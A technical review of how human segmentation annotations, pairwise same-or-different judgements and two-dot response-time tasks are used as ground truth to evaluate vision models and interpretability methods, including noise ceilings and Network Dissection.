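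*Predicting Foreground Object Ambiguity and Efficiently Crowdsourcing the Segmentation(s)* (2017) examined images in which three people had each outlined the main object. Some disagreed about detail, such as whether to include the strings on a ship, but others chose different objects altogether, such as a building or a traffic sign.

It is easier to tell when annotators have missed an object than when they have missed a boundary, because a car is either in the photograph or not. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* and found that missing objects were the main type of error in all of them. The number of annotated objects rose by 40% in the photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or crowded together. The corrections changed the models' scores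 but left their ranking largely stable. If the same holds for boundaries, omissions would distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models, but that isn't a safe assumption when the models differ in how much detail they produce.

Current methods reflect both explanations. *MEMO* (2026) tests an edge detector at 11 levels of detail and keeps the best result for each image, which makes sense if human drawings differ mainly in detail. *Msmsfnet* (2024) follows a common training rule for BSDS500, in which a pixel counts as an edge if at least three people marked it and is ignored if only one or two did. The rule keeps weak labels out of training but still treats a pixel that nobody marked as a definite non-edge.

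### Asking people for several answers

A single drawing can't show whether the person also saw other ways to divide the image. Hodge, Hollier and colleagues (2006), in *Eliciting Perceptual Ground Truth for Image Segmentation*, therefore asked 53 people to draw the different ways they saw trademarks and similar black-and-white figures, and to rank these ways in the order they perceived them. One figure had six bars, which people could see as separate parts or as two groups of three.

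For 82 of the 84 images, at least one participant drew more than one division. Nine images each received 17 or more different divisions. But most of this variety came from divisions that only one person drew. When the researchers counted only divisions that at least two people had drawn, the most common number per image was three, and only one image had more than eight. They treated these shared divisions as the core that a computer system should reproduce.

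A division's preference score is its share of the total points for the image. It earns 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second place, 1 for each third place, and smaller amounts for fourth and fifth. This keeps alternatives that a majority vote would discard, but it can score another division above the one most people saw first. If two people rank division A first and B second, and a third person draws only B, then B gets 7 points and A gets 6.

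The task may also have led people to favour small parts. When six triangles formed a hexagon, many participants drew the triangles but not the hexagon. Trademarks are also much simpler than photographs, so the number of shared divisions may differ for natural scenes.

Even a ranked list may be too restrictive if each division has to put every pixel in exactly one group. *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* (Saukkio, Haghbayan and Plosila, 2026) proposes a method that keeps overlapping groups. A patch of light that falls across an object can be one group and the object another, while a single Berkeley drawing cannot contain both in full.

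### Using the drawings to score an interpretability method

Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature responds to the dog's ear, and a researcher compares the edge of the active region with six people's Berkeley drawings. Under the standard rule, the same feature gets full precision on the edge where the ear meets the head if one of the six people drew that edge, and zero if nobody did.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for boundaries drawn by everyone, by only some people, and by nobody. If a method meant to divide the whole image misses a unanimous boundary, this is good evidence that its output differs from human grouping. Matching a boundary that only one person drew is weak evidence of similarity, because new participants judged such boundaries no stronger than the algorithms' false alarms. An edge that a method marks but nobody drew should not count as an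 error until someone has checked it, and a forced-choice test like that of Hou and colleagues is an easy way to do this.

Scoring only against unanimous labels would be simpler, but it would discard most of the boundaries, including many around small parts. A feature that responds to ears might then have no label to match. Unanimity also becomes rarer as more people annotate an image, so a boundary that is unanimous among five annotators could stop being unanimous among fifty.

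The shorter paper by Hou, Yuille and Koch offers a statistical model as an alternative to a strict cut-off. The model estimates each boundary's strength together with each annotator's tendency to draw boundaries of a given strength, so a label's weight depends on who drew it as well as on how many people did. In a further test with five participants, algorithms' boundaries won less often as the required strength rose. Researchers who use such a threshold have to decide how many boundaries to give up for more reliable ones.

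A method that learns from human drawings needs an additional check because it can raise its score by copying the annotators' habits. In *Segment Anything*, a detector trained on the COCO and LVIS outlines matched them better than SAM did, but people rated SAM's outlines higher in quality.

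## Building a segmentation map from same-or-different answers

When someone draws the boundaries in a photograph and leaves one out, the drawing doesn't show whether they saw it. *Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation* (Vacher, Launay and colleagues, 2023) replaced drawing with hundreds of quick same-or-different questions about pairs of points and calculated a segmentation map from the answers. The questions cover the whole image, so participants can't save effort by skipping part of it.

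### Objections to tracing

Vacher and colleagues see several problems with traced outlines. A smooth stroke takes less effort than a jagged one, so people may draw smoother boundaries than they see. Some people also make more effort than others, so their drawings may differ even when they see the same thing. Annotators work at their own pace, and one may study a picture for much longer than another. Existing datasets can be used to compare different people's drawings of an image, but not to measure how much one person's segmentation would change on another attempt.

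This last complaint matters most for scoring models. Pixels often don't contain enough information to determine where an object ends. If a person sometimes sees the dog's paws as part of the dog and sometimes as part of the grass, a model that splits its probability between the two matches that person better than a model that puts it all on one. Scoring against a single drawing would instead favour a model that put all its probability on the same answer as the drawing.

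Vacher and colleagues did not measure how much tracing smooths people's boundaries. They suggest using their method to find out, and acknowledge that the bias may not exist.

### A single trial

The participant first reads an instruction to divide the image into a set number of segments, or into as many as they choose. They then look at the image for three seconds and decide on a division. In each trial, two small red circles appear on a grey background for 300 milliseconds. The image then appears behind the circles for another 300 milliseconds, and everything disappears. The participant presses a key to say whether the two circles lay in the same segment, and the next trial begins.

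Pressing a key takes the same effort however jagged the boundary is. Some judgements are still harder than others, but the difficulty now shows up as slower or less consistent answers, which researchers can measure. The circles always lie on points of a coarse grid, and the finished map has one entry per point.

### From answers to probabilities

Vacher and colleagues assume that each location belongs to each of K segments with a certain probability. In the photograph of the dog on the lawn, K could be 2. A patch on the dog's back might have the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), which means the participant sees it as dog 90% of the time and as lawn 10%. A patch where the paws disappear into the grass might have (0.6, 0.4).

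The participant answers "same" when both patches seem to be dog or both seem to be lawn. If the two assignments are independent, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. This sum is the dot product of the two patches' lists of probabilities. With more segments, the sum has one term for each segment the patches could share.

The probabilities for all locations form a probabilistic segmentation map. Giving each location its most probable label turns this into an ordinary segmentation, in which both patches belong to the dog. The map then no longer shows that the participant would answer "different" about this pair 42% of the time.

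The answers for one pair of patches aren't enough to recover their probabilities. If the dog's back has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and its paws have (0.6, 0.4), they get "same" 58% of the time, but so would two patches that both have (0.7, 0.3). Comparing both patches with a third can distinguish these cases. If the dog's head is certain to be dog, with probabilities (1, 0), it gets "same" 90% of the time with the back and 60% with the paws in the first case, but 70% with each in the second. The whole map depends on many such overlapping comparisons.

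### Fitting the map

A computer starts with a guess for every probability and repeatedly adjusts the guesses to reduce the total squared error. Each tested pair adds the squared difference between the share of "same" answers and the dot product. If a participant answered "same" in six of ten trials and the dot product is 0.58, the pair adds (0.60 − 0.58)², or 0.0004. The probabilities at each location must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

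Statisticians more often fit yes-or-no answers by maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. Vacher and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same solution when the tested pairs meet certain conditions, and in their simulations the results matched even when the pairs met those conditions only approximately.

With realistic amounts of data, however, the fitted maps were noisy. In simulations with a known true map, continued fitting brought the predictions closer to the answers but moved the map further from the truth, because it fitted the randomness in the answers. Vacher and colleagues therefore added spatial regularization, which penalizes any location whose probabilities differ from the average of its neighbours. A constant, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the simulated maps two to three times more accurate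 on average, regardless of the number of simulated answers.

Regularization builds in the assumption that neighbouring locations usually belong together. This is reasonable for most photographs, but it can erase small segments, and it blurs sharp boundaries, which makes the locations beside them look uncertain. There is no clear rule for choosing λ. A smoothed map is weak evidence that people see compact regions, because the fitting favours such regions.

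### How many answers a map needs

Each location has K probabilities that add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are unknown. A grid of N by N locations therefore has (K − 1)N² unknowns, and participants must judge at least that many pairs. For five segments on a 16 by 16 grid, this is 4 × 256, or 1,024 trials, which is about 3% of the 32,640 possible pairs.

Ideally, each location would be compared with one location in its own segment and one in each of the other segments. Nobody knows the segments of a photograph in advance, so Vacher and colleagues recommend comparing each location with K others scattered across the image.

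### Where people were uncertain

Vacher and colleagues first tested the method with people on two artificial images, where they could control how ambiguous the boundary was. Each image had two regions filled with noisy stripes of slightly different orientation. The two ranges of orientation overlapped a little in one image and a lot in the other. A separate group of 15 people judged each image. Each person completed five blocks of 242 trials on an 11 by 11 grid, so each map is based on one person's 1,210 answers.

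The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when a location always belongs to the same segment and highest when all segments are equally likely. With two segments, entropy is 0.47 bits for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.97 bits for 0.6 and 0.4.

The ordinary segmentations of the two images were almost equally good, apart from a few noisier locations in the harder one. Entropy was about one standard deviation higher for the harder image. Uncertainty in the easier image was highest along the boundary between the textures, while in the harder image it spread more evenly. Outlines alone might not have shown this difference. The researchers did not use regularization here, so smoothing cannot explain the pattern. But they tested only one image per condition, and different people judged each, so the experiment is more a demonstration of the method than evidence for a general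 rule about perception.

The second experiment used eight cropped photographs from the Berkeley dataset and 64 people. To keep sessions short, each person answered only 128 questions about one photograph, and the researchers combined eight people's answers into one map. Participants chose their own level of detail. The fitting procedure allowed up to five segments, but the maps contained three for most photographs and two for the others.

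In one photograph, people sometimes separated a strip of dry grass from the ground but more often grouped the two together. The ordinary segmentation showed a single region, while the probabilistic map gave the grass a low probability of being a separate one. In another photograph, the probabilistic map assigned the locations around some branches partly to the branches and partly to the sky behind them.

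Because each map pools eight people's answers, it can't show whether all eight hesitated over the dry grass or a few of them always separated it and the rest never did. Vacher and colleagues acknowledge this. The regularization they used for the photographs may account for some of the uncertainty around the branches.

### One person's map of a photograph

A follow-up study, *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference* (Biswas, Vacher and colleagues, 2026), produced a separate map for each person. It mainly examined how reaction times depend on the distance between the dots, but its data can also be used to test the maps. Twenty-one people judged 12 Berkeley photographs on a 15 by 15 grid, with four to six people per photograph, which gave 58 maps.

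Biswas and colleagues found that in 35% of the 35,013 trials, a person's answer conflicted with the ordinary segmentation fitted to that person's answers. Some conflict is unavoidable, as the 42% in the dog example shows, and the image was on screen for only 150 milliseconds.

The 65% agreement is weak evidence for the maps by itself. Participants answered "different" in 69% of trials, so a rule that always predicted "different" would have matched more answers. A control experiment provides better support. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the pairs, the fitted maps had no meaningful relation to the photographs, whereas the maps fitted to the original answers followed things such as an elk, water, grass and trees.

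The conflicting answers were not random either. *Understanding the time course and spatial biases of natural scene segmentation* (Coen-Cagli, Vacher and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that people answer "same" less often as the dots get further apart, whether or not their map puts both dots in one segment. Biswas and colleagues found the same pattern. They attribute it to a general expectation that nearby things belong together, rather than to lapses of attention, which would not depend on distance.

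The dot product used in the fitting has no term for distance. If people often answer "different" about opposite corners of a lawn because the corners are far apart, even though they see the lawn as one thing, the fitted map may show the lawn as uncertain or split it in two.

The independence assumption also fails when a whole part switches between groups, as it would if a person changed their level of detail during the task. If a participant sees the paws as dog half the time and as lawn half the time, but always keeps the paws together, two patches on the paws would get "same" every time. To match the answers comparing the paws with the dog and the lawn, each of these patches needs the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), but the dot product then predicts "same" for the pair only half the time. Giving the paws their own segment would fix this prediction, but the map would then predict that they never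 belong with the dog.

Biswas and colleagues also showed each pair only once per person, so they inferred a person's variability from how consistent their answers about different pairs were. Anything the model leaves out, including the effect of distance, can therefore look like uncertainty. Asking about the same pair several times measures variability directly but multiplies the number of trials. In simulations by Vacher and colleagues, accuracy improved little after about ten repetitions.

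### Comparing groups of people

In *A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism*, Williams, Biswas and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 24 neurotypical and 13 autistic participants. Earlier studies had found differences in how autistic people separate textures and faces, but had mostly used simple images. Williams and colleagues told participants that no division was right or wrong, then asked them to divide photographs and textures into a set number of segments.

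Both groups produced meaningful maps in most blocks, 139 of 143 for neurotypical participants and 67 of 76 for autistic ones. The researchers discarded the other blocks because the maps had no spatial structure, which suggested random answers. They also discarded a block in which the participant had divided the image into four quarters.

For some images, the autistic participants' maps resembled one another less than the neurotypical participants' maps did, but the difference across all images was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the autistic participants' segmentations as more idiosyncratic. Overall uncertainty did not differ significantly either, and in both groups answers conflicted with the participant's own map in about 35% of trials. The clearest difference in the key presses was speed, with a median response time of 572 milliseconds for autistic participants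 and 445 for neurotypical participants. With no more than five people from each group per image, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the maps.

The uncertainty maps varied more between people than the segmentations did. People may therefore agree on the main regions of an image but be unsure about different places, so researchers would need a separate agreement score for each kind of map.

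### Setting the number of segments or leaving it free

The experiments differ in whether participants could choose the number of segments.

| Experiment | Number of segments | Grid | Answers per map | Source of each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacher and colleagues, textures | Set at 2 | 11 × 11 | 1,210 | One person |
| Vacher and colleagues, photographs | Free, fitted with up to 5 | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | Eight people |
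| Biswas and colleagues | Set at 3 to 5 | 15 × 15 | 450 to 900 | One person |
| Williams and colleagues | Set at 2 to 5 | 15 × 15 | 225 to 900 | One person |

Fixing the number of segments lets researchers work out how many trials they need and makes people's maps easier to compare. It also removes much of the difference in detail that complicates the Berkeley drawings. But someone who has to report five segments must invent divisions if they see two things in the image, or merge some if they see eight. In one photograph that Williams and colleagues used, some participants made a splash of water its own segment, some merged it with the surrounding water and others split it in two. Because the total was fixed, anyone who used an extra segment on the splash had one fewer for the rest of the scene, so a disagreement about the splash can cause a disagreement elsewhere.

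If the number of segments is not fixed in advance, researchers have to estimate it, and the level of detail becomes part of the result. Vacher and colleagues tested a simple method on simulated data with five true segments. When they fitted six or seven, the extra segments came out empty, so the largest number that leaves none empty is a good estimate. They concluded that the two or three segments they found in the photographs probably reflect the number participants used on average.

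That average may not match how most of the participants divided the photograph. The simulated answers all came from one map, whereas the answers about each photograph came from eight people who may have used different numbers of segments. If one person separated the dog's head and seven did not, the head might never appear as a segment. Participants may also choose less detailed divisions because they have to remember them through more than a hundred brief trials.

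None of these experiments isolates the effect of the instruction. Vacher and colleagues set the number for the textures but not for the photographs, and Biswas and colleagues used only one number for each photograph. A direct test would show the same photographs to some people with a set number and to others without one.

### Using the answers to test a model

Time is the main obstacle to using the task on a large scale. At the median pace of the texture experiment, 1.33 seconds per trial, a map of five segments on a 16 by 16 grid takes about 23 minutes without breaks. A 32 by 32 grid would need four times as many trials and take about an hour and a half. Fifteen segments on the smaller grid would take about 80 minutes, whereas Berkeley annotators could draw 10 to 20 segments in less than five minutes.

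The coarse grid also limits what the maps can test. Biswas and colleagues used photographs 256 pixels wide, so each cell of their grid is about 17 pixels wide. The Berkeley benchmark requires boundaries to match within about four pixels, so these maps are too coarse for it. The grid is a better match for vision transformers, since a model that cuts an image into 256 patches uses a similarly coarse 16 by 16 grid.

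Vacher and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the burden on each person. One is to collect a few answers each from a very large number of people, which again mixes differences between people with each person's own uncertainty. The other is to calculate the probabilities from visual features of the image, so that the computer fits only a few weights instead of a separate set of probabilities for every location. They tried the second method with the textures, using the strength of the stripes in 36 ranges of orientation as the features. The fitted weights showed that participants relied mainly on the orientations that distinguished the two regions, and on a wider range of them in the harder image.

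Researchers should be careful about using a vision model's activations as the features. The resulting human map would contain only divisions that the activations can express, so it would tend to favour that model in a later comparison.

Researchers can avoid this by skipping the human map and scoring models directly on the answers. Any method that gives each patch a probability of belonging to each group also predicts the chance of a "same" answer for every pair of patches. Researchers could turn a set of sparse autoencoder features into such groups and compare the predictions with people's answers. This needs no smoothing and no estimate of how many segments people saw. They should compare the score with that of a rule based only on the distance between the dots, which would already predict some of the answers.

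*Are we ready to tackle perceptual segmentation of natural scenes?* (Coen-Cagli and Mamassian, 2025), a review by two of the method's developers, argues that machine segmentations are impressive but still need to be aligned with human maps from objective tasks like this one. The task is objective in that every participant sees the image for the same length of time in each trial and answers with a single key press. It has no correct answers, so a model whose answer differs from a participant's is not necessarily wrong.

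## Whether vision models group image regions as people do

Researchers can use same-or-different answers to reconstruct how people divide an image, or test directly whether a model predicts people's responses. Adeli and colleagues tested a model's predictions directly in March 2026 with their two-dot task, in which people judge whether two dots lie on the same object. They took the correct answers from existing object annotations.

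### The two-dot task

The experiment used 255 photographs and 1,020 trials, divided equally among four conditions. The second dot was either close to or far from the central dot, and either on the same object or on a different one. About 18 of the 72 students judged each trial.

People answered correctly in 90% of trials, and no participant scored below 78%. Accuracy ranged only from 89% to 92% across the four conditions, so response times are more informative about which pairs were hard. People responded faster when the dots shared an object, and for those pairs they took longer when the dots were further apart. Response times showed no such distance effect when the dots were on different objects.

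In an earlier paper, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), Adeli and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could explain this. Attention starts at one place on an object and spreads through patches with similar features, so it would take longer to reach a distant dot on the same object.

A standard vision transformer runs the same number of steps for every image, so its step count can't serve as a response time. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) instead used a recurrent network, which updates its activations repeatedly, on a two-dot task with white outlines of objects. Adeli and colleagues trained a small extra network, called a readout, to predict people's response times from a vision model's activations.

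### Reading answers and times from patches

For each trial, the readout receives the activations of the two patches under the dots. In the transformers tested, each patch has 768 activations, so the readout receives 1,536 numbers. It passes them through two hidden layers and outputs either a same-or-different answer or a predicted response time. Training changes the readout but not the vision model.

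With this method, DINOv3 reached 91.9% accuracy on the same-or-different question, where guessing would give 50%, and DINOv2 reached 89.0%. The DINO models learn without labels, by making two networks produce consistent outputs for different views of the same photograph. A transformer trained on labelled photographs reached about 71%, and a convolutional network trained the same way reached 60.0%.

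DINOv3 is slightly more accurate than people, but both accuracy figures measure agreement with the annotations. A model and a person can be right equally often and still make mistakes on different images, which is why *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compares them trial by trial. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya, 2026) found that several models with high benchmark accuracy agreed relatively poorly with people on tests of Gestalt grouping. Predicting response times is therefore a better test of whether a model resembles people.

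### The noise ceiling

Individual response times are noisy, because a person may be slow for reasons unrelated to the image. Averaging over participants reduces this noise. For close dots, a randomly chosen same-object trial was faster than a randomly chosen different-object trial about 59% of the time with single responses and 71% of the time with averages. The averages still contain some noise, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly.

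To estimate the noise ceiling, Adeli and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves and averaged each half's times for every trial. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages, which measures how similarly the two sets rank the trials from fastest to slowest. The mean correlation over 20 such splits was 0.42. They also correlated each model's predictions with the half-group averages and divided the result by 0.42, which raised DINOv3's correlation from 0.348 to 0.83.

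A score of 1 on this scale means the model predicts one half of the participants as well as the other half does. A perfect model could score higher, because each half's averages come from only about nine people per trial and are therefore noisy predictors.

*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos et al., 2019) gives a formula for the highest correlation a perfect model can be expected to reach with noisy data. This ceiling is the square root of the share of variance in the data that reflects real differences between the items. The correlation between two equally noisy halves of the group, here 0.42, estimates that share. A perfect model should therefore correlate with a half-group's averages at about √0.42, or 0.65. Measured against this ceiling, DINOv3 scores 0.54. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so the result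 is only approximate for rankings.

*The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* compares baboons' behaviour with that of artificial networks and neurons. It corrects the raw correlation by dividing it by the geometric mean of the two systems' reliabilities. A model that always gives the same output for a given input has a reliability of 1, so the divisor is again √0.42 and the ceiling is the same.

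| Model | Raw correlation | Divided by 0.42 | Divided by 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, transformer | 0.348 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| DINOv2, transformer | 0.324 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | 0.321 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| MAE, transformer | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DINO, transformer | 0.298 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Supervised transformer, 1,000 categories | 0.249 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Supervised transformer, about 21,000 categories | 0.247 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
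| Supervised convolutional, about 21,000 categories | 0.235 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Supervised convolutional, 1,000 categories | 0.197 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The choice of ceiling affects how close the best model appears to be to human behaviour, but not the ranking of the models. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also describe a correction for the smaller size of each half, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Here it gives 0.59, the agreement expected between two groups as large as the full one. This value is useful for comparing a model with averages over all the participants.

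DINOv3's predictions also correlated with people's response times within each of the four conditions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43. The predictions therefore reflect more than people's general tendency to respond faster when the dots are on the same object.

Adeli and colleagues repeated the analysis with a linear readout and got the same ranking of models. They concluded that the flexibility of the original readout does not explain the differences between models. But a linear readout of two patches adds a separate score for each patch, so it can't compare them. Some of its success may come from properties of a single patch, such as whether the dot is near an edge or in a cluttered area. Alternatively, because each patch's activations include information from the rest of the image, the second patch's activations alone may indicate whether it belongs to the central object.

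### Affinity maps and object-centricity

Without a trained readout, affinity maps show how a model relates patches to one another. Adeli and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the patch under the central dot and every other patch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patches' activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the dot is on a dog, a good affinity map is bright over the dog and dark elsewhere.

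To score a map, they applied a threshold and counted the patches above it. Suppose a photograph has 40 patches on the dog and 160 elsewhere. If 30 dog patches and 16 others exceed the threshold, the true positive rate is 30/40, or 0.75, and the false positive rate is 16/160, or 0.10. Plotting the two rates against each other at many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the object-centricity score. The score is roughly the probability that a random patch on the object is more similar to the dot's patch than a random patch outside it is. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

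Across the nine models, object-centricity had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with how well a model predicted human response times. But the models aren't independent cases, because four belong to the DINO family and four are supervised. Every DINO model predicts these times better than every supervised one, so anything else that distinguishes the two groups would also correlate with predictive ability.

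### Training models to copy patch similarities

An intervention is better evidence than a correlation across existing models. Adeli and colleagues trained four supervised models to copy DINOv3's Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. If a model represents objects clearly, patches on the same object have high similarity to each other.

The researchers retrained only the last block of each model. The training objective penalised both wrong image labels and differences between the model's Gram matrix and DINOv3's. Accuracy on the two-dot question rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and object-centricity approached that of the DINO models.

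The rise in object-centricity is unsurprising, because an affinity map is one row of the Gram matrix, so a model that successfully copies DINOv3's matrix must produce similar affinity maps. The models also became better at predicting people's response times, which is more informative because response times were not part of this training. On the scale that divides by 0.42, the two transformers' scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. The convolutional networks improved less.

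A control experiment tested whether copying any part of DINOv3 would be enough to improve the scores. When the two transformers copied DINOv3's summary of the whole image instead of its patch similarities, their scores stayed at 0.59 and 0.58. The improvement therefore depends on the patch similarities, but these reflect texture and category as well as object boundaries. Copying the patch similarities of a model with weak object structure would show whether the object structure itself causes the improvement.

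DINOv3's own training included a similar step, called Gram anchoring. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that large-scale training degraded the model's patch features and that Gram anchoring repaired them. It keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model while letting the activations themselves change. According to *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), its effects vary with the size of the model and with the model whose similarities it copies. Adeli and colleagues used only one source model, so other sources may not produce the same gains.

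Models retrained to copy the Gram matrix labelled photographs as accurately as models retrained the same way without copying it. A model's patch similarities can therefore become more human-like without the model getting better at its main task.

### How the design limits human disagreement

The design of the two-dot experiment excluded much of the disagreement between people. Adeli and colleagues removed ambiguous images, took the correct answers from existing annotations and played a warning tone when a participant made an error. A participant who sees a rider and horse as one thing, when the annotations separate them, learns from the tone to answer as the annotators would.

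Clear images and feedback make response times easier to interpret, because they give participants a common task and the times mainly reflect how quickly people solve it. If half the participants answered "same" and half "different", their average time would combine two different judgements. But the 90% accuracy doesn't measure how often people would agree without feedback, and it isn't comparable to agreement in the Berkeley drawings, where people chose their own level of detail.

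Selecting clear images may also have lowered the noise ceiling. If the remaining trials are similar in difficulty, small random differences in people's times can easily change the order of the trials. The ceiling of 0.42 therefore applies to this set of trials and not to human grouping in general.

With about 18 people per trial, researchers could also test whether a model predicts the share who answered "same". This share would distinguish pairs that everyone judges slowly but in the same way from pairs that people disagree on. A stronger test would remove the warning tone and restore the ambiguous images, because a model may match people on clear objects but not on a dog's paws in long grass.

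### Testing object binding against labels

Some tests don't use human responses to the grouping question. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations indicate which patches belong to the same object, a property known as object binding. The test used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, so the correct answers again came from annotators.

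Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input without changing the model. Their most successful probe converts each patch's activations into a shorter list of numbers, multiplies the corresponding entries of two patches' lists, then adds some of the products and subtracts the others. It converts the total to a probability that the patches belong to the same object. Unlike a linear readout, this probe compares the two patches directly.

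Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on the large version of DINOv2, 84.2% on a supervised transformer and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

The result for MAE conflicts with the two-dot experiment, where MAE predicted human response times better than the supervised transformers did. The experiments used different photographs and model sizes, which may explain some of the conflict. Another possible reason is that response times depend on more than whether the two dots are on the same object. MAE's activations might contain information about contrast or position that helps predict response times, even if they contain little about which patches share an object.

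### Telling apart objects of the same kind

A probe can succeed by recognising categories instead of individual objects. If one patch looks like part of a dog and the other looks like lawn, the probe can answer "different" whether or not the model represents the dog as an individual. Two dogs side by side are a harder test because their category doesn't distinguish them. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructs the pairs that Li and colleagues used and estimates that only 1.0% came from two objects of the same category.

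Li and colleagues examined this problem in a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them as cars.

*Objects as Addresses* tests the distinction more strictly. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs split across two objects of the same category, matching the two sets for the distance and direction between patches. Without this matching, distance alone would identify the same-object pairs with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. With matching, the similarity of patches' ordinary activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. The best measures based on attention, the mechanism that determines which other patches each patch takes information from, scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.81.

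Adeli and colleagues found the strongest object structure in DINOv3's deeper layers. This is compatible with late layers merging similar cars, because grouping by category works well when an object's surroundings belong to other categories. Their object-centricity score may therefore overstate how well a model separates two similar objects, which people usually find easy to tell apart.

Probes also identify patches on the same object less reliably when the patches are far apart. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested probes like those of Li and colleagues on only pairs of patches from the same object. For large objects in DINOv3, the average probability of a "same" answer fell from 0.74 for patches at most three steps apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 steps apart. High overall accuracy can hide this decline because randomly chosen patches on the same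 object are usually close together.

Distance also affects people, but differently. In the two-dot task, they responded more slowly when dots on the same object were further apart, but their accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. The distances in the two studies may not be comparable, and the warning tone may have kept people's answers consistent. Coen-Cagli and colleagues found that, without feedback, people answer "same" less often when the dots are further apart.

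### Which cues the models use

Even when a model and a person group the same patches, they may rely on different cues. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether models use good continuation, one of Wertheimer's grouping principles. They trained probes on images of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches to break the smooth outlines.

The probes were generally more accurate on the intact blobs, which suggests that continuation helps the models group patches. But accuracy on the scrambled images was still far above the 50.1% that always giving the same answer would achieve, so proximity and other cues must also contribute. Tartaglini and Lepori then disabled the parts of each model that responded most strongly to continuous outlines. In many cases this reduced accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, which is evidence that those parts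 help produce the grouping. It is unclear how much those parts contribute in photographs, where many cues are available at once.

Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses the information that their probe detects. They shuffled the relevant component of the activations among patches and measured how well the model still supported segmentation. The average overlap with the correct regions fell from 44.14% to 39.20% for categories and from 35.14% to 28.19% for individual objects. This suggests that the component is useful for segmentation. However, the method assumes that the probe separates grouping information cleanly from everything else. If it doesn't, the shuffling may also have damaged other information.

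### From grouped patches to understandable features

These experiments show that some models' activations contain information about objects and that this information partly predicts how quickly people group them. They don't test whether a person can understand any feature inside the models. Li and colleagues' probe combines many dimensions of the activations, and it performed worse when restricted to comparing one dimension at a time. The grouping information is spread across dimensions, so someone who inspects single units may not find it.

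Affinity maps also compare patches only within one image. Suppose a model represents a dog with one pattern of activations in one photograph and a completely different pattern in another. Both affinity maps can be perfect as long as the dog's patches resemble one another within each photograph. But a person who studied a feature that responded to the dog in the first photograph could not predict where it would respond in the second. People can understand a feature from examples only if it responds to the same kind of thing across images, and an object-centricity score does not measure this. Real models are more consistent than the one in this example, but grouping within images and consistency across images can still vary separately. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation across six models between scores on Li and colleagues' benchmark and people's ability to locate features.

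## Human-marked regions as the answer key for network units and heatmaps

To test whether a unit or feature responds to the same kind of thing in different images, researchers can compare its activations with regions that people have labelled in a large collection of photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for single units of convolutional networks. Researchers also score heatmaps against regions that people have marked as relevant to a class. In both cases, people mark the regions only once, and researchers can then use them to score any number of models.

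### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The answer key is Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

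The procedure tests each unit against every concept:

1. Pass all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map for each image to the size of the labelled image, and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union between the marked and the labelled pixels across the whole dataset, leaving out images with no labels of the relevant kind.
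5. Give the unit the concept with the greatest overlap, and call the unit a detector if the overlap is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then count how many different concepts have a detector in a layer, and use this number to compare networks.

The 0.5% threshold limits how high the overlap can be, so the cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it seems. Suppose every image has object labels and cars cover 2% of all pixels. Even if everything the unit marks is part of a car, the overlap is 0.5/2, or 0.25. For a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels, as sky might, the maximum is 0.04, so no unit could exceed the cut-off.

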